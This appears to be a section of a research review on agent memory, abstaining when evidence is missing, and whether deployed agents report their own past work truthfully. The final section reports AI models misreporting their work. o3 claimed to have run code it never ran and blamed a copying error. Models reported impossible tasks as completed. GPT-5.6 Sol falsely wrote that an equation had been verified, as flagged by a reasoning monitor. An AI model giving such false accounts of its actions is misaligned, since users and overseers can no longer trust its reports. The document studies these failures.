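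Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories*, ran a similar test on simulated device logs. Each log lists commands that a device accepted or rejected, such as switching to channel A, and a question might ask which channel the device was last switched to by time 20. The researchers cut the logs off at 768 tokens. They proved a shortened log insufficient by constructing a second history that obeys the same rules and produces the same visible text but has a different answer. For example, if the visible log ends with a switch to A at time 10, an unseen switch to B at time 20 would change the answer. If the shortened log includes a record from after time 20, it is sufficient, because the log is in order and nothing relevant is missing.

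The prompt explained these rules and told the models to reply "UNDETERMINED" if the visible text did not settle the answer. There were 320 questions about 80 histories, and the researchers could classify all but 13 of the shortened logs:

| | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient logs (104): right answer | 83 | 77 |
| Sufficient logs: needless abstention | 4 | 23 |
| Insufficient logs (203): abstention | 7 | 21 |
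| Insufficient logs: guess that matched the full log | 87 | 85 |
| Insufficient logs: guess that did not match | 109 | 97 |

Abstention recall was therefore 3% for Qwen and 10% for DeepSeek, despite the explicit instruction. Ordinary accuracy would not show this. Qwen matched the reference answer on 181 of the 320 questions with shortened logs, but at least 87 of those matches were guesses. It matched on only 166 with complete logs, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might conclude that cutting the logs helped.

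In an earlier run with 160 questions, Xue and colleagues replaced the one outcome that decided the answer with "WITHHELD" and left the rest of the log unchanged. Qwen abstained once. It matched the hidden answer 72 times, compared with 111 when it could see the outcome.

Both models ran with reasoning turned off and a limit of 64 tokens per reply, so they might do better if they could reason at length. A short program that follows the stated rules handled every classified case correctly, so the task isn't hard in principle. The study confirms that models guess from partial evidence, but it has no run without a log, so it can't show that the partial evidence made them guess where they would otherwise have abstained.

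### Reading: when an outdated fact is next to the current one

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, looked at errors that remain after a successful search. They used a numbered list of 455 statements in which later ones replace earlier ones. An early statement gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one gives Thomas Kyd, so "Thomas Kyd" is the right answer. Of the 100 questions, 74 have an outdated statement like this. Qwen2.5-7B answered from the statements that a BM25 keyword search returned, and only the amount of text varied:

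| Retrieved text | Average statements | All questions | With an outdated statement | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 4 | 45% | 25.7% | 100% |
| 128 tokens | 9 | 40% | 20.3% | 96.2% |
| 256 tokens | 17 | 36% | 16.2% | 92.3% |
| 512 tokens | 34 | 32% | 12.2% | 88.5% |

The retrieved text always included the newest statement, so missing evidence can't explain the errors. For the 74 questions, it also always included the outdated statement, even at 64 tokens, so the extra text made an existing conflict harder to resolve.

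A second experiment isolates the effect of the outdated statement. For each of the 74 questions, the model received the newest statement and three unrelated ones, and it answered all 74 correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated one and kept the prompt and the number of statements the same. Accuracy fell to 44.6% (33 of 74). The accuracy of the larger Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 cases where either model went from right to wrong, the official scoring classed the new answer as the outdated value.

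The prompt for this experiment asked for the shortest possible answer and did not offer abstention. An earlier prompt had encouraged Qwen2.5 to reply "UNKNOWN", with these results on the same 74 questions:

| Statements supplied | Right | Outdated | "UNKNOWN" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 28 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| Newest and three unrelated | 39 | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| Newest, outdated and two unrelated | 9 | 27 | 38 | 0 |

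Poikarayil and colleagues dropped this prompt because the many abstentions obscured how often the model chose the outdated value. All of the abstentions were needless, and the model abstained on 46 questions even when the only statement it was given contained the answer. Adding the outdated statement hardly changed the number of abstentions, but it replaced most of the right answers with outdated ones. Offering "UNKNOWN" therefore made the model decline many questions it could have answered, and did not prevent it from choosing outdated values when the statements conflicted.

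The effect may not be the same size for the robot. In many of these pairs, the outdated statement is true in the real world and the newest one is absurd, for example that the capital of Australia is Oderzo. The model may have given the answer it learned in training, whatever the order of the statements. A model would not have learned a usual position for a mug as firmly as it learned that Canberra is a capital. Swapping the order of the two statements, or using invented names, would show how much of the effect comes from the age of the fact.

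Deleting old facts, as Mem0 does, would avoid the conflict but also lose the mug's position at step 3. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) keeps old facts in the store and leaves them out only when the question is about the current state. On tests of this kind, this method beat the better of its baselines by 11 to 26 points with four models.

### When the agent has to act on what it found

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) test whether agents use a remembered fact when carrying out a task. Their benchmark, MERIT, covers customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a customer and the agent might agree on a refund in one session and change the amount in a later one, before the agent has to pay it. An automatic check makes sure the agent can learn the amount only from memory.

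With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and embedding search as the memory, the search returned the latest value in 55 of these tasks, and the agent acted on it in 30 of those (55%). Apart from the retrieved memories, the prompt was the same as for the other memory designs. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 67%. The true figure is probably above 55%, because the program that looks for the value in the agent's actions sometimes misses it when it is in a different format. A person checked 100 cases and found seven mistakes by the program, all of this kind.

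Mishra and Mishra attribute this to the search returning old and new values side by side without indicating which is newer. Other results support their explanation. When three agent models could read the full earlier sessions in order, they completed every task that involved an updated fact. With embedding search, their success rate ranged from 30% to 95%, depending on the model and the type of work. With a summary that a model rewrote after each session, it ranged from 80% to 100%.

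MERIT gives no credit for abstaining, which can make a careful agent look forgetful. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the refund tasks even with the full sessions in its prompt. It quoted the right amounts but sometimes asked for a supervisor's approval instead of paying, because its only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. That could well be the right decision in a real shop.

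### Can a memory be worse than none?

In the main test in *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a system learns which tool works for a task, and then the working tool changes without notice. After the change, a memory that keeps every entry active succeeded 21.0% of the time, while having no memory succeeded 30.9% of the time. The paper's own design, which withdraws an entry after repeated failures and moves it to an archive, succeeded 95.0% of the time. All methods received the same tasks in the same order, over 50 random runs of 160 tasks.

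However, no language model took part in this test. A fixed program chose the tools, and it had no option to abstain. The result shows what happens to a system that follows its stored entries, but not how often a language model would do so. Zhou and colleagues give a condition that separates the two. Let $\xi$ be the chance that the search returns an outdated entry, $\eta$ the chance that the system then follows it, and $b$ the benefit of the other, still current entries compared with having no memory. Memory does harm when

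$$\xi\eta>b.$$

In Poikarayil and colleagues' swap, the outdated statement was always present, so the results give a rough value of $\eta$ for real models, about 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.12 for Qwen3-14B. Memory still helped Qwen2.5-7B, which got none of the 74 questions right without any statements. An outdated memory is worse than no memory only if the system would have done reasonably well without memory.

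Zhou and colleagues tested the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 100 questions about replaced facts. It scored 58.3% when the memory kept every statement, and 89.0% when outdated statements were either withdrawn or overwritten with the new value. They did not run the model without memory, so this test can't show whether keeping every statement is worse than having no memory. It probably isn't, as Qwen2.5 scored 19% without memory.

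### Diagnosing one wrong answer

These experiments suggest a way to trace a single error. Say the question is still where the mug was at step 3, and the robot replies, "There was no mug." Someone with access to the raw record can go through the following steps:

1. Read the raw record and check that it settles the answer. Step 3 shows the mug on the kitchen table, so it does. "Who moved the mug?" fails this check by Xue and colleagues' method, because a history in which Bob took the mug and one in which Alice took it would leave the same record. Any name would be a guess, and no repair to the memory system would help.
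2. List the whole store without using the search, as Ma and colleagues do. If no entry has the mug on the table, the fault is in storing, and the repair has to start from the raw record.
3. Look at what the search returned. If the store contains step 3 but the search brought back only step 18, where the table is empty, the fault is in finding. All of the evidence has to be there. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) blames the model whenever the search returned at least one relevant memory. By that rule, the model would be at fault for miscounting the kitchen visits even if it had received only one of the two.
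4. If step 3 was in the prompt, the fault is in reading. Ask again with step 3 alone, then with step 3 and a hallway step, then with step 3 and step 18. If only the last version produces "There was no mug", the later observation misled the model. If the hallway step is enough to cause the error, the model is sensitive to any extra text.
5. Correct only the stage under suspicion and ask again several times. If step 3 was missing from the store, paste it into the prompt. A robot that still denies the mug has a reading fault as well, which the storing fault had hidden. If it now answers correctly, change the text to put the mug on the windowsill and check that the answer changes too, since "on the kitchen table" is also what a guess would produce.

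If the error was in storing or finding the evidence, answering "There was no mug" is a second error, a failure to abstain. Fixing the search would prevent the second error on this question, but not on the next question whose evidence is missing.

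## Attempts to make systems abstain when evidence is missing

If the robot has no evidence about whether the bathroom floor is wet, better search won't help it answer. To stop it from guessing, a developer has to change how the system chooses between answering and declining. Researchers have tried this in the prompt, inside the model while it reasons, between the search and the answer, and in training. Any of these methods can also make the system decline more questions that it has the evidence to answer.

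### A fixed hint and stored lessons

The simplest method is to tell the model that it may decline to answer. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a hint with four memory methods. The agents answered general-knowledge questions by searching Wikipedia for up to ten rounds. The hint told the agent to abstain if it couldn't give a valid answer, to ask for crucial missing information, and to point out false premises.

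The memory in this study contains lessons from 200 practice questions, not a record of the episode someone is asking about. One lesson, for example, is to check the scientific basis of a speculative concept when searches for it are inconclusive. The agent gets at most two lessons before each new question. A household robot might have a lesson about checking that an object exists before describing it. That lesson could help with the vase, but it wouldn't include the mug's position at step 3.

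The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3.2 on two datasets, KUQ (written by crowd workers) and UAQFact (generated from a database of facts). Half of the 400 test questions in each are unanswerable. "Acceptable" is the share of unanswerable questions on which the agent refused, corrected the premise or asked for clarification, and "right" is its accuracy on the answerable ones.

| Added to the prompt | KUQ, acceptable | KUQ, right | UAQFact, acceptable | UAQFact, right |
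|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% | 51.0% | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| Fixed hint | 60.7% | 44.7% | 87.0% | 51.2% |
| Expel | 33.0% | 51.5% | 73.7% | 60.7% |
| MemEvolve | 38.8% | 51.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| AWM | 35.8% | 49.3% | 75.0% | 62.7% |
| AgentKB | 24.3% | 49.2% | 77.0% | 56.5% |
| "Workflow" lessons only | 60.8% | 50.2% | 77.0% | 59.7% |

On KUQ, the hint raised scores by 41 points on unanswerable questions and lowered them by 6 on answerable ones. On UAQFact, it raised them by 22 and lowered them by 13. Tan and colleagues attribute such losses to excessive caution. But they accept only exact matches with the reference answer, so the hint may also have made some right answers too wordy to match.

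Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much weight each figure gets. Tan and colleagues combine the two into a joint score, weighting accuracy at 0.7 and acceptable replies at 0.3. With these weights, the hint raises the KUQ score from 41.6 to 49.5. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which are not in the paper, it lowers the score from 47.9 to 46.3. The hint improves the joint score only when unanswerable questions get more than about 13% of the weight for KUQ, or 38% for UAQFact. If only 6% of a system's questions are unanswerable, as in LongMemEval, and each question counts equally, neither trade is worthwhile. This calculation treats a wrong answer and a needless abstention as equally bad, which they often aren't.

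The last row of the table shows workflow lessons, which are numbered procedures that a model writes after a successful practice run. They matched the hint's gain on KUQ and lowered accuracy by less than one point, but the result had a standard deviation of almost 10 points over three runs. With the other main model, Qwen3-235B, workflow lessons raised acceptable replies only from 20.2% to 30.8%, while the plain hint raised them to 60.8%. When DeepSeek was given both the hint and Expel's lessons, it gave acceptable replies to 87.5% of KUQ's unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell to 38.0%.

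Lessons from one dataset transferred poorly to the other. Across the two models and four memory methods, lessons from KUQ lowered the joint score on UAQFact in seven of eight cases. Lessons from UAQFact raised the joint score on KUQ for DeepSeek and lowered it for Qwen with all four methods. They helped in all eight cases on a third dataset, whose unanswerable questions ask about invented entities, but by less than 4 points each. Lessons about household questions may therefore not help with questions about a software log.

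The lessons seem to work mainly by changing how the agent decides, not what it finds. Tan and colleagues gave the agent its lessons with searches it had made without them, then removed the lessons and gave it the searches it had made with them. For DeepSeek with AWM on KUQ, the joint score was 45.9 with only the lessons, 42.8 with only the searches made using them, and 41.6 with neither. This is encouraging for agents that answer from a fixed log, although Tan and colleagues didn't test that.

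In a single run, the newer GPT-5.5 still gave acceptable replies to only 22.5% of KUQ's unanswerable questions without help, and to between 24% and 30% with lessons. Its accuracy on answerable questions also rose by 2 to 4.5 points with lessons. The study didn't test the hint on GPT-5.5.

### Detecting doubt while the model reasons

A model may express doubt in its reasoning about whether a question can be answered, then give a definite answer anyway. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found such cases using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, and letting them reason for longer generally reduced abstention further.

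Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to use that doubt in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They gave reasoning models maths problems with something missing, such as a calculation using an undefined operation $\otimes$. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models often invented the missing information (one made up a shipping charge of $9.99) or reasoned in circles until they ran out of tokens. When the researchers interrupted the circling models and asked for an immediate answer, the models correctly abstained at least once in more than half of the cases. That measure is generous, since a long chain of reasoning can be interrupted at many points.

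Their method adds a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. If $x$ is the vector of activations at one layer, the probe computes

$$p=\sigma(\theta\cdot x),$$

where $\theta$ is a list of learned weights and $\sigma$ turns the sum into an estimated probability that the question is unanswerable. The researchers trained it on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. While the model works on a new problem, the system

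1. splits the reasoning into segments, for example at the word "wait";
2. averages the probe's estimates so far at the end of each segment;
3. adds an instruction if the average passes a threshold, warning that information may be missing and forbidding assumptions;
4. lets the model stop early and either answer or abstain.

The probe therefore only triggers a warning, and the model still makes the decision. The table gives results with and without the method on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems.

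| Model | Abstained on unanswerable | Also gave the right reason | Right on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 14.4% → 53.2% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 33.5% → 62.7% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 48.2% → 69.0% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Accuracy falls by only 1 to 2.5 points. The models gave the right reason for between 78% and 88% of the additional abstentions (middle column), so they weren't just refusing whenever they saw the warning. When Liu and colleagues kept the early stop but removed the warning, the Llama model made up answers more often than it did with no intervention.

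It is less clear that this would work for an agent's memory. The maths problems themselves leave out information, which a careful reader can notice without any other document. For a question like "What colour was the vase on the table?", the missing information is in the record, so a probe would have to detect that the retrieved steps don't answer the question, even when they mention a red mug. The method also needs access to the model's activations, which developers who use a model through an API don't usually have.

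### Refusals from a structured memory

A developer without that access can still change what the answering model receives. In *REMem*, Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026) built a memory system that stores each event as a dated sentence and as separate facts with start and end times. It keeps facts that contradict each other, so it would keep both the mug on the table and the later empty table. When a question arrives, an agent searches by word or meaning, filters by date and follows links, taking up to three steps on LoCoMo. It then answers or replies "no information available".

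Unusually, Shu and colleagues kept LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions and counted refusals on all 1,986 questions. They compared REMem with Mem0 and with Graphiti, which, like REMem, builds a graph of dated facts. The two middle columns below show approximate counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

| System | Refusals | Correct | Needless | Abstention recall | Abstention precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
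| REMem | 344 | 252 | 92 | 56.8% | 73.3% |
| Graphiti | 954 | 371 | 583 | 83.6% | 38.9% |
| Mem0 | 90 | 36 | 54 | 8.1% | 40.0% |

REMem declined about 6% of the answerable questions and Graphiti about 38%. Graphiti caught more of the false premises, but a memory system that declines more than a third of answerable questions would be hard to use. REMem accepted 43% of the false premises. In a sample of 100 of REMem's errors on LoCoMo, 18 were abstentions on questions where the search had found the answer.

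By the estimate from EMemBench, Mem0 abstained on about half of all questions when GPT-5.1 did the answering, but here, with GPT-4.1 mini, it refused fewer than one in twenty. So how often a memory system abstains can depend on the answering model, the prompt and the data. The scoring may also explain some of the difference. Like Terranova and colleagues, the researchers looked for the phrase "no information available", but they also counted a missing answer as a refusal, so a crash would count as one.

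The comparison also leaves out plain search. GPT-4o mini scored 84 on the same adversarial questions when Terranova and colleagues gave it the ten messages most similar to each question. They didn't report how often it abstained needlessly, so REMem may still have the better balance, but these results can't show that the graph is the reason.

### Asking whether the evidence is enough

*From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents QEMem, which explicitly checks whether it has found enough evidence to answer a question. After a first search, a model writes a card for each useful piece of evidence, with a claim, a quotation, its source and, where relevant, a date. In the same step, it judges whether the cards together are sufficient. If they aren't, it describes what is missing and writes new queries. The search ends when the model judges the evidence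 sufficient, when nothing new turns up, or when the budget runs out.

The answering model then gets the cards whatever the verdict was, so "insufficient" leads to more searching rather than an abstention. With Claude Opus 4.5, the check triggered an extra search on 131 of LoCoMo's 1,540 answerable questions, which raised accuracy on those from 61.8% to 71.0%. The researchers left out the adversarial questions, so they didn't measure what happens when more searching can't help.

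It would be tempting to turn the same verdict into a rule for abstaining. Their figures suggest that this would go badly. The check fired on 21.1% of the questions whose evidence was incomplete and on 7.3% of those whose evidence was complete. Since about 142 questions had incomplete evidence at that stage, roughly 30 of the 131 alarms were justified. A system that abstained on every alarm would decline about 100 questions for which it had everything it needed, and would go on to answer about 110 for which it didn't. (Some of those 110 may be fine, because a fact can appear in a message that LoCoMo's annotators didn't list.)

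A quotation on a card can be accurate even when the claim above it isn't fully supported. With Opus, 97.7% of the quotations matched their source apart from small formatting differences. But when a judge compared a sample of the claims with their cited sources, it found an estimated 67% fully supported. Most of the others got the main fact right but added a detail, such as a date, that the source didn't establish.

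### When the sources disagree

Sometimes the record contains conflicting answers. Bob says he put the mug in the dishwasher, but a camera log shows it on the windowsill. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) simulates such conflicts for 480 invented people with five sources each: a profile, a planner, a daily self-report, an activity log and a device log. For example, planners overstate how much people exercise, and devices miss days. Each question has three or four possible answers, and a system can also skip it.

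Their best method learns from labelled examples how each source tends to distort the truth. In its basic form, if source $s$ reports $x_s$, the probability of answer $v$ is

$$P(v\mid x_1,\ldots,x_5)\;\propto\;P(v)\prod_{s=1}^{5}P(x_s\mid v).$$

If "exercised daily" appears in a planner almost as often for lazy people as for active ones, that entry hardly changes the result. The system skips a question when the leading answer isn't far enough ahead. The researchers chose the required lead using a separate group of simulated people.

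This method got 80.3% right when it had to answer every question. When it could skip questions, it answered 78.3% of them and got 85.3% of those right. Out of 100 questions, skipping reduces the right answers from about 80 to about 67 and the wrong answers from about 20 to 11 or 12, so the system loses 13 or 14 right answers to avoid about 8 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which may well be true for questions about medical records but probably isn't for questions about everyday objects such as mugs.

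Language models did worse at both parts of the task. The best one got 70.0% right from the raw documents, even when given a description of each source's bias. Letting the models skip questions improved their accuracy by less than 2 points. GPT-5.4 skipped 5% to 8% of the questions, and DeepSeek V3.2 skipped none. The comparison somewhat favours the trained method, which had labelled examples of people to learn from when the language models did not. Yang and colleagues also invented the biases, and real people's sources may not be wrong so consistently.

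### Training a model to answer, ask or abstain

A system that can only answer or refuse will sometimes refuse when it should have asked a question. It can also answer when it should have asked, as in an example from *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026). Someone who has been in their job for fourteen months asks whether they are entitled to redundancy pay. The system finds the right law, which requires two years of service, but says yes without asking how long they have worked there.

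Baidya divides the information a question needs into what the system knows and what is missing. The system should answer if nothing is missing, ask if the user could supply the missing part, and abstain if the user couldn't. If someone asks a robot "Is the mug where I left it?", the robot should ask where they left it, because they know. If they ask "Who moved the mug?", it should abstain. In the bathroom floor example, the system could also go and look, an option the scheme doesn't include.

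Baidya fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 9,000 worked examples to teach it the three choices. Abstention recall rose from 13.3% to 58.1%, and the rate of hallucinated answers fell from 42.7% to 33.8%. The average F1 score over the three actions was 55.6%, compared with 35.3% for the best untrained system, so the model still often chose the wrong action. Recall and hallucination rates also don't measure how many good answers were lost through training. That requires a measure like Yoon and colleagues' "excessive refusal".

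Tan and colleagues tripled acceptable replies on KUQ with a few lines of text, and Liu and colleagues got large gains without changing the model's weights. Baidya's conclusion that only training can make systems abstain is therefore too strong. Baidya based it on three search systems without such training, which all kept answering when evidence was missing. One of them, with better search and a step for checking its own replies, hallucinated more than the simplest system (51.7% against 42.7%).

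Training can also make abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of the Tülu models released after each stage of training. Abstention recall improved overall, but not for questions that lack necessary context, which most closely match an agent's missing evidence. The final stage, which rewards answers that pass an automatic correctness check, lowered abstention recall. Kalai and colleagues' argument would explain this drop if the check gives no credit for "I don't know", but a shortage of unanswerable problems in that stage could also explain it.

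The obvious fix is to change the training reward. Training could include unanswerable questions and reward abstaining on them, or it could deduct points for errors on all questions, as in the threshold rule. With the first method, a model could learn to recognise unanswerable questions from their wording alone, as the fine-tuned model on AbstainEQA seems to have done. The second also penalises errors when the question is answerable but the model's evidence is inadequate.

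For an agent with a memory system, the reward should depend on what the model had in its prompt, with a separate penalty for a failed search. A reward based on the full record would discourage the model from honestly abstaining when the search failed.

### What should the reply say?

So far an abstention has mostly counted as one thing, but a robot can decline in several ways, and evaluators disagree about which ones count. AbstentionBench counts replies that express uncertainty, add caveats or answer only part of the question. The judge in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* rejects partial answers as well as hedged ones. *Know Or Not* (2025), a library for testing systems on questions outside their documents, excludes any attempt to answer "in any way, shape or form". Here is how the written rules would apply to replies to "Who moved the mug?":

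| Reply | AbstentionBench | AbstainEQA | *Know Or Not* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| "I checked all 18 steps, and none shows who moved it." | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| "It left the table between steps 3 and 18, but I can't say who took it." | Counts | Probably doesn't | Probably doesn't |
| "Do you mean the red one?" | Counts | Counts | Unclear |
| "Probably Bob, about 60%." | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

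The last reply succeeds under one rule and fails under the other two, so abstention rates from different benchmarks aren't comparable. REMem's scoring would reject all five replies because none contains the required phrase. Tan and colleagues' judge is closer to AbstentionBench. Its instructions include an example of an acceptable reply that gives a television character's full name and says that her address isn't available.

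These rules are for grading, and the easiest reply to grade may not be the one a person needs. "I don't know" doesn't tell the person whether to check the raw log, send the robot back or ask Bob. An accurate account of what the robot searched helps them decide. A language model can easily write "I checked all 18 steps" after reading only five, so the program that ran the search should supply the number.

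A partial answer is often the most helpful, but the grader must score the time window and the missing name separately, as BEAM's judge does with its list of points. A clarifying question is worth an extra turn only if the person has the missing information. There was only one mug, so asking "Do you mean the red one?" would delay the robot's admission that it doesn't know.

A confidence figure would let people apply their own threshold, but it has to reflect how often the system is right. Yang and colleagues' system can calculate one because it has labelled examples of how often each source is wrong. A language model that outputs "60%" may have no such basis, and Wang and colleagues' tests showed how inaccurate stated confidence can be. Until the robot has a record of how often its guesses about Bob are right, it would do better to give the time window without naming Bob.

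## What deployed agents say about their own earlier work

People ask working agents what they did, for example whether the tests passed or which pages they read. An agent's log lists its tool calls (the commands it ran, the searches it made and the files it opened), so if an agent says it ran a program and the log contains no such call, the claim is false.

Researchers have published transcripts for a few cases that contain both the work and the model's account of it. For most of the figures below, the developer or a hired evaluator compared the account with the work and published only the totals.

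### o3 and the code it never ran

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that had no tool for running code. In one published conversation, a user asked for a random prime number, and o3 claimed to have generated and tested one in Python. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying error. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety report on a later model, acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported unfinished tasks as finished and invented past experiences.

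Transluce's proposed explanation is that reasoning models lose access to their earlier reasoning. Before each reply, the model writes a long private chain of reasoning, which the software removes before the next turn. If the user then asks "How did you get that number?", the model's context contains the number but not the reasoning that produced it. The model may then give the most plausible account, which for a large prime number involves a program.

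This explains why o3 might not know the answer, but not why it didn't admit that. It also applies only to follow-up questions, since the model still has its reasoning when it writes its first reply. Transluce suggested several other causes:

- The model learned from text by people who really did run code.
- It learned to go along with what the user seems to assume.
- Its training rewarded right answers and gave it little reason to admit that it couldn't solve a problem, much as Kalai and colleagues argue about grading.
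- It had tools during training and behaved as if it still had them.

One could test the first explanation by leaving the old reasoning in the prompt for half of the conversations and asking the same follow-up questions. If the false accounts mostly disappeared, the missing reasoning would be the main cause.

A case with the smaller o3-mini shows that missing reasoning can't be the full explanation. Halstead and Westover asked it to give the result of some code and to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that on difficult requests like this, the model's reasoning often shows an intention to deceive the user about the work. In this case, the model had its reasoning available when it wrote its answer. They suggest that the behaviour may come from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before answering, but they also list other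 hypotheses.

Users also complained about the released o3. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, thezvi quotes one who found that the model tried to slip made-up information into his email drafts. Nobody else can check such reports without logs.

### Missing images and broken tools

OpenAI has since measured this kind of behaviour in its system cards. In one test, the model gets questions about scientific charts with the charts removed. In another, it gets questions that require a web search, but the browsing tool is disabled or returns errors. In a third, it gets a coding task with an obstacle it can't overcome, such as missing network access. The first two columns of results come from the GPT-5 card and the other two from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. All four models are reasoning models, and lower is better.

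| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% |
| Image removed, strict answer format | – | – | 34% | 89% |
| Browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Impossible coding task | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |

OpenAI calls these figures deception rates, but in the GPT-5.2 version of the image test, the model counts as deceptive if it attempts an answer at all. By the definition used here, that is a guess. If someone removed the picture from step 3 and the robot still said the mug was red, it would fail this test even if it hadn't noticed that the picture was missing.

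GPT-5 did much better than o3, partly because OpenAI had trained it on these kinds of task and rewarded it for admitting when it couldn't do them. On AbstentionBench, which covers many other kinds of unanswerable question, abstention recall rose only from 44% to 53%. This suggests that the training didn't generalize very well to unfamiliar kinds of question, although AbstentionBench may just be harder.

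The later models did worse on removed images. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2's result to prompts with a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 followed instead of saying that the image was missing. The strict format accounts for the difference between 54% and 89%, but not for the 20-point gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the format was lenient. GPT-5.1 scored the same with either format, so a strict format doesn't force a model to guess. The rise from GPT-5's 9% is harder to interpret because the two cards describe the scoring differently.

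### Work reported as done

The coding test is closer to a question about the agent's past, because the model has to report what it did. GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. OpenAI says some of GPT-5.2's higher deception rate comes from tasks that didn't match the code it was given. In those tasks, the model often tried to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely claim success.

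OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a test by Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception in AI models. GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, more often than the earlier models GPT-5.4 (7%) and GPT-5.3 Codex (10%).

Such rates depend heavily on the definition. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a stricter definition of deception lowered the rate on an impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%. So the 29% for GPT-5.5 is best compared only with the other two figures in the same card.

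By September 2026, the results were better. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the coding test counts misleading statements in the final reply, including false reports of completed actions, tool access and checks. The search test counts replies that don't acknowledge the search tool was unavailable. The table compares each GPT-6 model with an earlier one at the highest reasoning setting.

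| New model | Compared with | Misleading reports on coding work | Missing search tool not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | About a quarter as often | About a tenth as often |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | About an eighth as often | About a sixteenth as often |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | Less than a third as often | About a third as often |

The text of the card gives only these ratios, and a fall to a quarter could mean from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%. GPT-6 Sol also took a slightly updated version of the tests, so its larger improvement doesn't show that it is more honest than Astra. OpenAI ran the tests without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour, so the rates in those products may be lower.

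### When the agent no longer has its history

In the o3 case, the system removed part of the agent's history and the user then asked about that part. The same can happen in a long task if the software shortens earlier steps to fit them in the prompt. Suppose a user says at step 2, "Don't change the settings file", and a summary at step 200 leaves this out. At step 300 the agent changes the file. If the user asks why it ignored the instruction, the agent may reply, "You never told me that". This is false, just as the robot's "I never saw a mug" is false after a summary has dropped step 3.

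In a 2024 trial of ChatGPT, Wu and colleagues found this kind of loss in a released product, where compressing the assistant's notes often altered facts it had recorded correctly. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra* that earlier models sometimes lost track of the original request or of earlier constraints on longer tasks. It doesn't publish a log with this statement, so outsiders can't tell whether the software removed the instruction or the model overlooked it. To find out, they would need both the log and the shortened text that the model received, as in the diagnosis of the robot's wrong answer about the mug.

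A related error is treating existing work as one's own, which GPT-5.5 did more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI found this by giving the model the first part of real internal coding sessions and having it continue them. In some of those sessions, GPT-5.4 had done the earlier work, and OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether continuing another model's work contributed to the error. A log of who made each change would help the agent avoid this error.

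### Guessing or lying?

OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. This covers both an agent that has lost its log and guesses that the tests passed, and one that has just seen them fail and reports a pass. Only the second is a deliberate falsehood, which requires that the model had information against its claim, used that information, and made the claim anyway.

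The transcript alone can sometimes rule out a lie. If a model says "the tests passed" when the failing results were no longer in its prompt, the claim is at worst a guess. If the results were still there, the model may have lied, or it may have misread them, like the models that chose an outdated fact over the current one next to it.

The model's written reasoning is the most direct evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. According to the program that monitors the model's reasoning, the model knew this was false. When the user challenged it, the model found that the script had been given the expected result instead of computing it. If the monitor is right, the model lied, but OpenAI published only the monitor's summary and not the log, so nobody outside the company can check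 how the monitor reached that conclusion.

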